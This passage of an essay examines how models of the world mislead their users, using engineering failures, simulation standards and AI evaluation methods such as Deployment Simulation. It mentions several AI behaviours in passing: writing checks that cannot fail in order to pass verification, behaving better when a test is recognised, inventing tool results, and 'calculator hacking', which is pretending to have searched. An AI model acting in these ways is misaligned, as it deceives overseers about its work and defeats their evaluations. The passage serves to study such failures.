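If proofs took less work, developers could verify more of each system. seL4's developers believe they could eventually remove several of their assumptions, because researchers have already verified assembly code and low-level hardware management in other projects. In Fonseca's study, communication code caused 5 of the 11 boundary bugs, and verifying it could have prevented them.

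Even a proof that is easy to write can prove the wrong thing. The specification bug in Chapar was a check that tested a condition the program had just confirmed, so the check could never fail. A programmer made that mistake by accident, but an AI system rewarded whenever its program passes verification might learn to write such checks, or to crash a prover whose build tool reports a crash as success. Developers will need to protect the checking tools and have someone else write or review the specification. AI could help with the review, for example by finding cases where two possible specifications give different results and asking people which result they want.

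Some software will also continue to rely on a proof about its design rather than its code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, from Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, warns that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, whether the programmers are people or language models. An AI system that proves the code itself correct would remove this particular weakness.

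The distance between the model and the world would stay the same. In the example with a distance of 0.01, replacing a modelled risk of one in a million with a complete proof lowers the limit on the real risk from 1.0001 percent to 1 percent. AI systems could help reduce the distance by searching sensor recordings for events that are impossible in the model, but somebody has to make the recordings first.

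## What the cases share, where they differ, and what reduces the mismatch

Improving a proof doesn't make its model match the world more closely, so people need other ways to find a mismatch. The table compares the main cases by what was wrong, what evidence existed before the harm, and which check would have revealed the error. For the experiments, "harm" means failure outside the model.

| Case | What the model got wrong | Did the error grow? | Contrary evidence before the harm | What happened to the evidence | Check that would have caught the error |
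|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery | Elapsed time, converted in two different ways | Yes, with every tick | Israeli data; radar echoes outside the range gate | The Army set no time limit; the computer ignored the echoes | A tracking test with the clock set to 100 hours |
| Sleipner A | Shear force too low, wall strength too high | No | No measurements, though a hand calculation gives the force | The software left the weak spots off its list for review | Hand calculation for the force, breaking real concrete for the strength |
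| Schiaparelli | Its own orientation | Yes, for about a second | Correct radar distances | The software combined them with the wrong orientation | Timing the gyroscopes' saturation signal; a rule against negative altitudes |
| Hakuto-R | The height of the ground | It jumped at the cliff | Correct laser readings | The filter rejected them as a sensor fault | Simulated descents over the new route |
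| Texas solar plants | Protection functions missing from plant models | No | Similar losses in California since 2016 | Most owners did not follow the voluntary guidelines | Feeding recorded faults into each plant's model |
| Robots in Habitat | Robots that slide along walls | No | None inside the simulator | – | Running the same policies on a real robot |
| Agent trained in a learned Doom | Fireballs that vanish or never appear | No | None inside the model | – | Scoring the agent in the actual game |
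| FourCastNet without strong storms | How strong tropical storms develop | Yes, as the storm strengthened | In some forecasts, a starting storm beyond the training range | The network predicted that the storm would weaken | Testing on strong storms left out of training |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A real internet taken for a simulated one | Its stated doubts shrank as it worked | The registry's bot check, security certificates and the date | The model explained them away | Checking for an open connection before the run |
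| Verified server software | Networks that repeat or split messages | No | The known behaviour of real networks | The proofs did not cover it | Tests of the specification and the boundary code |

### What happened to the contrary evidence

In most of the real incidents, correct information existed before the harm. The Patriot's computer and Hakuto-R's filter discarded it because it didn't match a wrong prediction, and Mythos 5 treated the correct date in much the same way.

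Another source of information that did not share the fault might have helped all three landers. Giving more weight to sensor readings would not have saved Schiaparelli, which did use its radar, or ispace's second lander, whose range finder failed.

Most of the checks in the last column would have cost little, though a few, such as breaking real concrete, would have cost more. People can list these checks now because they know what went wrong. Before the event, they would have had to pick each one from hundreds of other possible checks.

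Detecting an error that grows over time also takes a long test. Mythos 5 expressed fewer doubts as it worked, so an evaluation that stopped early would have made it look much more careful than it was.

### People who consult a model and machines that act on it

When a machine acts on a model directly, nobody can bring in knowledge the model lacks. The staff at Thule's command centre had time to notice that the alarm came without any predicted impacts. But Schiaparelli's software released its parachute as soon as it calculated a low altitude, and Mars is too far away for anyone to have intervened. The same mistake can also occur in many machines at once, as it did when inverters across Texas reacted to one short circuit.

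People in charge of a model can correct it only if they have information that did not come through it, and enough time and authority to use that information. At Sleipner, designers, consultants and a checking firm all had months to find the error, but they looked mainly where the software's results led them. The Patriot's operators were expecting a Scud but saw an empty screen.

### Errors met by chance and errors found by search

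Suppose a model greatly overrates one action in every 1,000. Someone who chooses an action for unrelated reasons has a 0.1 percent chance of picking a bad one. If a planner compares n independently chosen actions, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of overrating each action, the chance that it overrates at least one is 63 percent for 1,000 actions and over 99 percent for 5,000. The planner will choose an overrated action if it looks better than all the accurately rated ones. Average accuracy is therefore a much less useful measure for a model that an AI agent plans with than for one that a person occasionally consults.

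The distinction isn't entirely sharp, because people optimise too. Sleipner's designers removed weight and steel where their calculations allowed it, so they removed too much where the calculations overestimated strength. It also doesn't always take a search to run into a model's errors. In the most predictable version of the learned Doom game, almost any controller got a perfect score. Weather forecasters don't search for errors, yet their models can be least accurate for the most destructive storms.

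### Assumptions on paper and assumptions in weights

A reviewer can go through seL4's list of assumptions item by item. A neural network's assumptions are spread over millions of weights, and ECMWF's staff discovered their network's reliance on soil moisture only after it predicted rain that did not fall.

But a written assumption is useful only to someone who can read it and has a reason to. Manufacturers keep the protection code of solar inverters private, so outsiders can't read the assumptions in it. Mythos 5 wrote its assumption in plain language many times, but the AI system monitoring it believed the assumption. Writing assumptions down would not have helped at Thule, because no list would have included the Moon.

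### Credibility standards for simulation

Engineering organisations have rules for deciding how far to trust a simulation. NASA first developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* in response to a 2004 report on the lessons of the Columbia space shuttle accident. The current edition (2024) contains 43 requirements. A project must record its model's purpose and assumptions, and how much a wrong answer would matter. It must also verify and validate the model and record the model's domain of validity, which NASA calls the domain of validation.

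The standard grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4 on each of several factors, including the quality of its data, its verification and its validation. A comparison with a more detailed model can also count toward a validation grade, if that model has earned the same grade.

| Level | Evidence required for validation |
|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, over its full range of operation |
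| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, over much of that range |
| 2 | At least some important outputs match a similar system, within that range |
| 1 | The problem is clearly stated and the conceptual model suits it |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

On this scale, the detailed plant models that ERCOT held but had never validated would score 1 at most. NASA also requires a warning on any result from outside the validated range, stating which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. If ispace had followed such a rule, it would have had to add a warning to every earlier descent simulation when it changed the landing site.

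Under NASA's standard, each project decides what grade is good enough, and a project under pressure to meet a launch date could set its thresholds low. The minimum for a favourable comparison is also weak, because it requires only some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurement. A model that predicts 100 ± 40 overlaps with a measurement of 150 ± 20, although the central values differ by a third of the measured one. A less certain model passes more easily, so a project needs to set a stricter criterion.

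A more basic limit is that the domain of validation covers only values of the model's inputs. A check against it can detect a wind speed outside the tested range, but not a rising Moon if the model has no input for the Moon.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for particular fields, described in its *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* (2026). The oldest covers the mechanics of solid structures such as Sleipner's walls. Its 2019 edition, reaffirmed in 2025, is the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2025). VVUQ 20, for fluid flow and heat, gives a method for estimating a model's accuracy for one quantity at one tested point, and a 2024 supplement explains how to combine the results for several quantities or points. VVUQ 40, for medical devices, calls for more evidence when a decision relies heavily on the model and a mistake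 would do more damage. In 2026 ASME added a worked example, which assesses a model of part of an artificial knee.

These rules mainly suit models that people consult. Older NASA guidance for software engineers noted that an earlier edition of the NASA standard did not cover models embedded in software, which would include the one inside a lander. Separate software rules did call for documenting such models. AI raises further difficulties because, as NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* points out, it behaves probabilistically, depends on data and can drift over time. An engineer can chart the validated range of a wing model by speed and altitude, but there is no comparable chart for a network that takes photographs or conversations as input. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard.

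### Tests designed to break a model

Testers can also look for conditions in which a model fails. They can push an input to an extreme, such as setting a Patriot clock to 100 hours, or withhold part of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong storms. They can deliberately break a verified program and check whether its proof still passes. Optimisers can help expose faults too. In Habitat, policies learned to slide along walls, which revealed a fault in the simulator when researchers compared them with a real robot.

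Such tests are good at showing that a failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it will happen, because the testers deliberately chose difficult conditions. If a language model gives a harmful answer to 10 percent of hostile questions, its developer still doesn't know whether ordinary users will see one such answer a day or a thousand.

AI models can also recognise many tests, and may behave better than usual when they do. In a study at OpenAI, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. Many of the evaluations were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

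### Deployment Simulation: predicting misbehaviour from real conversations

That study is part of OpenAI's work on a method called Deployment Simulation, which replaces invented tests with old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of real conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the proportion it flags is the predicted rate for the new model. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the predictions.

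The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven of which concern content, such as hate, extremism and encouragement of delusions. Of the other nine, most are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results, and one is the model saying that it is being tested.

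The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April predictions, which have the important safeguard of being blind to the outcomes. The researchers ran the tests on earlier models entirely in hindsight.

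In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 percent) for OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before. Each case is a change in one content category between one model and the next. The researchers counted only categories that both methods covered and changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

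The simulation was right in five cases where the usual tests were wrong, and was never wrong where they were right. Three of those five cases concerned extremism, where the usual tests found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16. The evidence favours the simulation, but the 13 larger changes are too few to show by how much.

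**Predicting the rate.** OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows some of the predictions for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
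|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for GPT-5.4. Assuming that the rate would stay the same would have produced an error of about a factor of three.

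Across all 20 categories, the simulation was closer than that simple assumption in 11, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI rightly argues that large changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change a lot, and so can't tell which predictions to rely on. A predicted jump is still a good reason to investigate, but developers have little reason to be reassured by a predicted fall, such as the one for fabricated facts.

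Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The users and the model were then the same as in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a mismatch in the software that generated the replies, and has since corrected that mismatch.

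Tools are harder to reproduce. An agent may search a website that has changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding agents working for OpenAI's staff. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 percent of comparisons. After they gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 percent. That is about the same as guessing, but it doesn't show that the simulated responses were correct.

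OpenAI says the experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked.

The main study simulated only one reply at a time, so a failure like Mythos 5's, which came more than a thousand actions into a task, would not have appeared in it. It also left out business customers, programmers' direct access and conversations with attached files. The prediction and the check made after release both rely on the same grader, so if the grader misses a kind of deception both times, the prediction will look accurate. Detecting deception also often depends on reading the model's written reasoning, which might be harder to understand in future models.

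The method did have some success with a problem nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the simulated replies would have found it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight, so it is little evidence of how well the method would find rarer ones.

Outside researchers can try the method with public data. When the team used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims, at least for chat.

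### Runtime checks with a fallback controller

Testing ends before a system has encountered most of the conditions it will work in. Runtime checks keep running during operation and switch control to a simpler backup when measurements contradict the model. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such checks for their world models, and the European space standards body, ECSS (2024), gives guidelines for using machine learning inside a similar arrangement, which it calls a "safety cage". Engineers don't have to understand everything the network does, as long as they understand the check and the backup.

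The check has to react early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a delivery robot's fallback is to brake. The distance it needs is

distance = speed × detection time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

At 2 metres per second, with a detection time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop. At twice the speed, with the same check and brakes, it needs 5.2 metres. A robot that can see obstacles only 3 metres ahead can therefore stop in time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

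Detecting a fault faster usually means more false alarms. If the normal difference between prediction and measurement follows a bell curve, a check that triggers at three standard deviations will trigger by chance on 0.27 percent of readings, or about once every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. Requiring three such readings in a row reduces false alarms to about one every two months if the errors are independent, but detection then takes the 0.3 seconds in the example. Real sensor errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent than this.

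Engineers must also make sure the check doesn't repeat the controller's mistake. A backup that used Schiaparelli's calculated orientation would have failed too, and Hakuto-R's filter was itself a runtime check.

The Texas solar plants show a different problem with fallbacks. Their inverters shut down when they detected something unexpected, which was safe for the inverters but harmed the grid. Before choosing a fallback, designers need to ask what will happen if every copy of the machine uses it at the same moment. Some systems have no safe state to fall back to. A lander halfway down can't stop and wait for instructions the way a car can at the side of the road.

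### Gradual deployment with the power to stop

Developers can limit the damage from a mismatch they have missed by starting with few users or machines, measuring what happens, and expanding only if the results are good. As with the self-driving car's test miles, early success is limited evidence. A thousand independent uses without a failure rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million further uses would produce about 3,000 failures, so a cautious developer would move to perhaps 10,000 uses next.

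Simulation can remove obvious faults before this process begins. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and it has exposed failed tool calls and missing software for reading tool calls. Tools that would change a customer's records return artificial responses in the correct format, so the simulation can show whether an agent calls the right tools in the right order, but not what the bank's own systems would do. Nubank therefore still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

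A small release might also have corrected OpenAI's worst prediction quickly. The first 20,000 replies would contain about seven cases of calculator hacking at the real rate, compared with about 0.3 at the predicted rate, a large enough difference to show that the prediction was wrong.

A slow start helps only if somebody can act on what it reveals. The Army had corrected the Patriot's software before the attack at Dhahran, but the new version arrived there a day after the attack. ERCOT has little authority over solar plants that are already connected. A developer who wants to be able to stop needs to decide in advance which results would justify stopping, and to have a way to reach every copy of the system quickly.

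The stages also have to include the conditions that cause the failure. A Patriot battery could lose a Scud after running for a day but not after eight hours, so running a hundred batteries for eight hours each would not have exposed the problem. Texas connected its solar plants one at a time, and each could work normally until a fault occurred nearby. Statoil had only one platform to lower into the fjord. When the first failure could be an attack on a real company or the release of a pathogen, a developer has to rely on evidence gathered before the system acts, even if it is incomplete, or keep the system from taking that kind of action.
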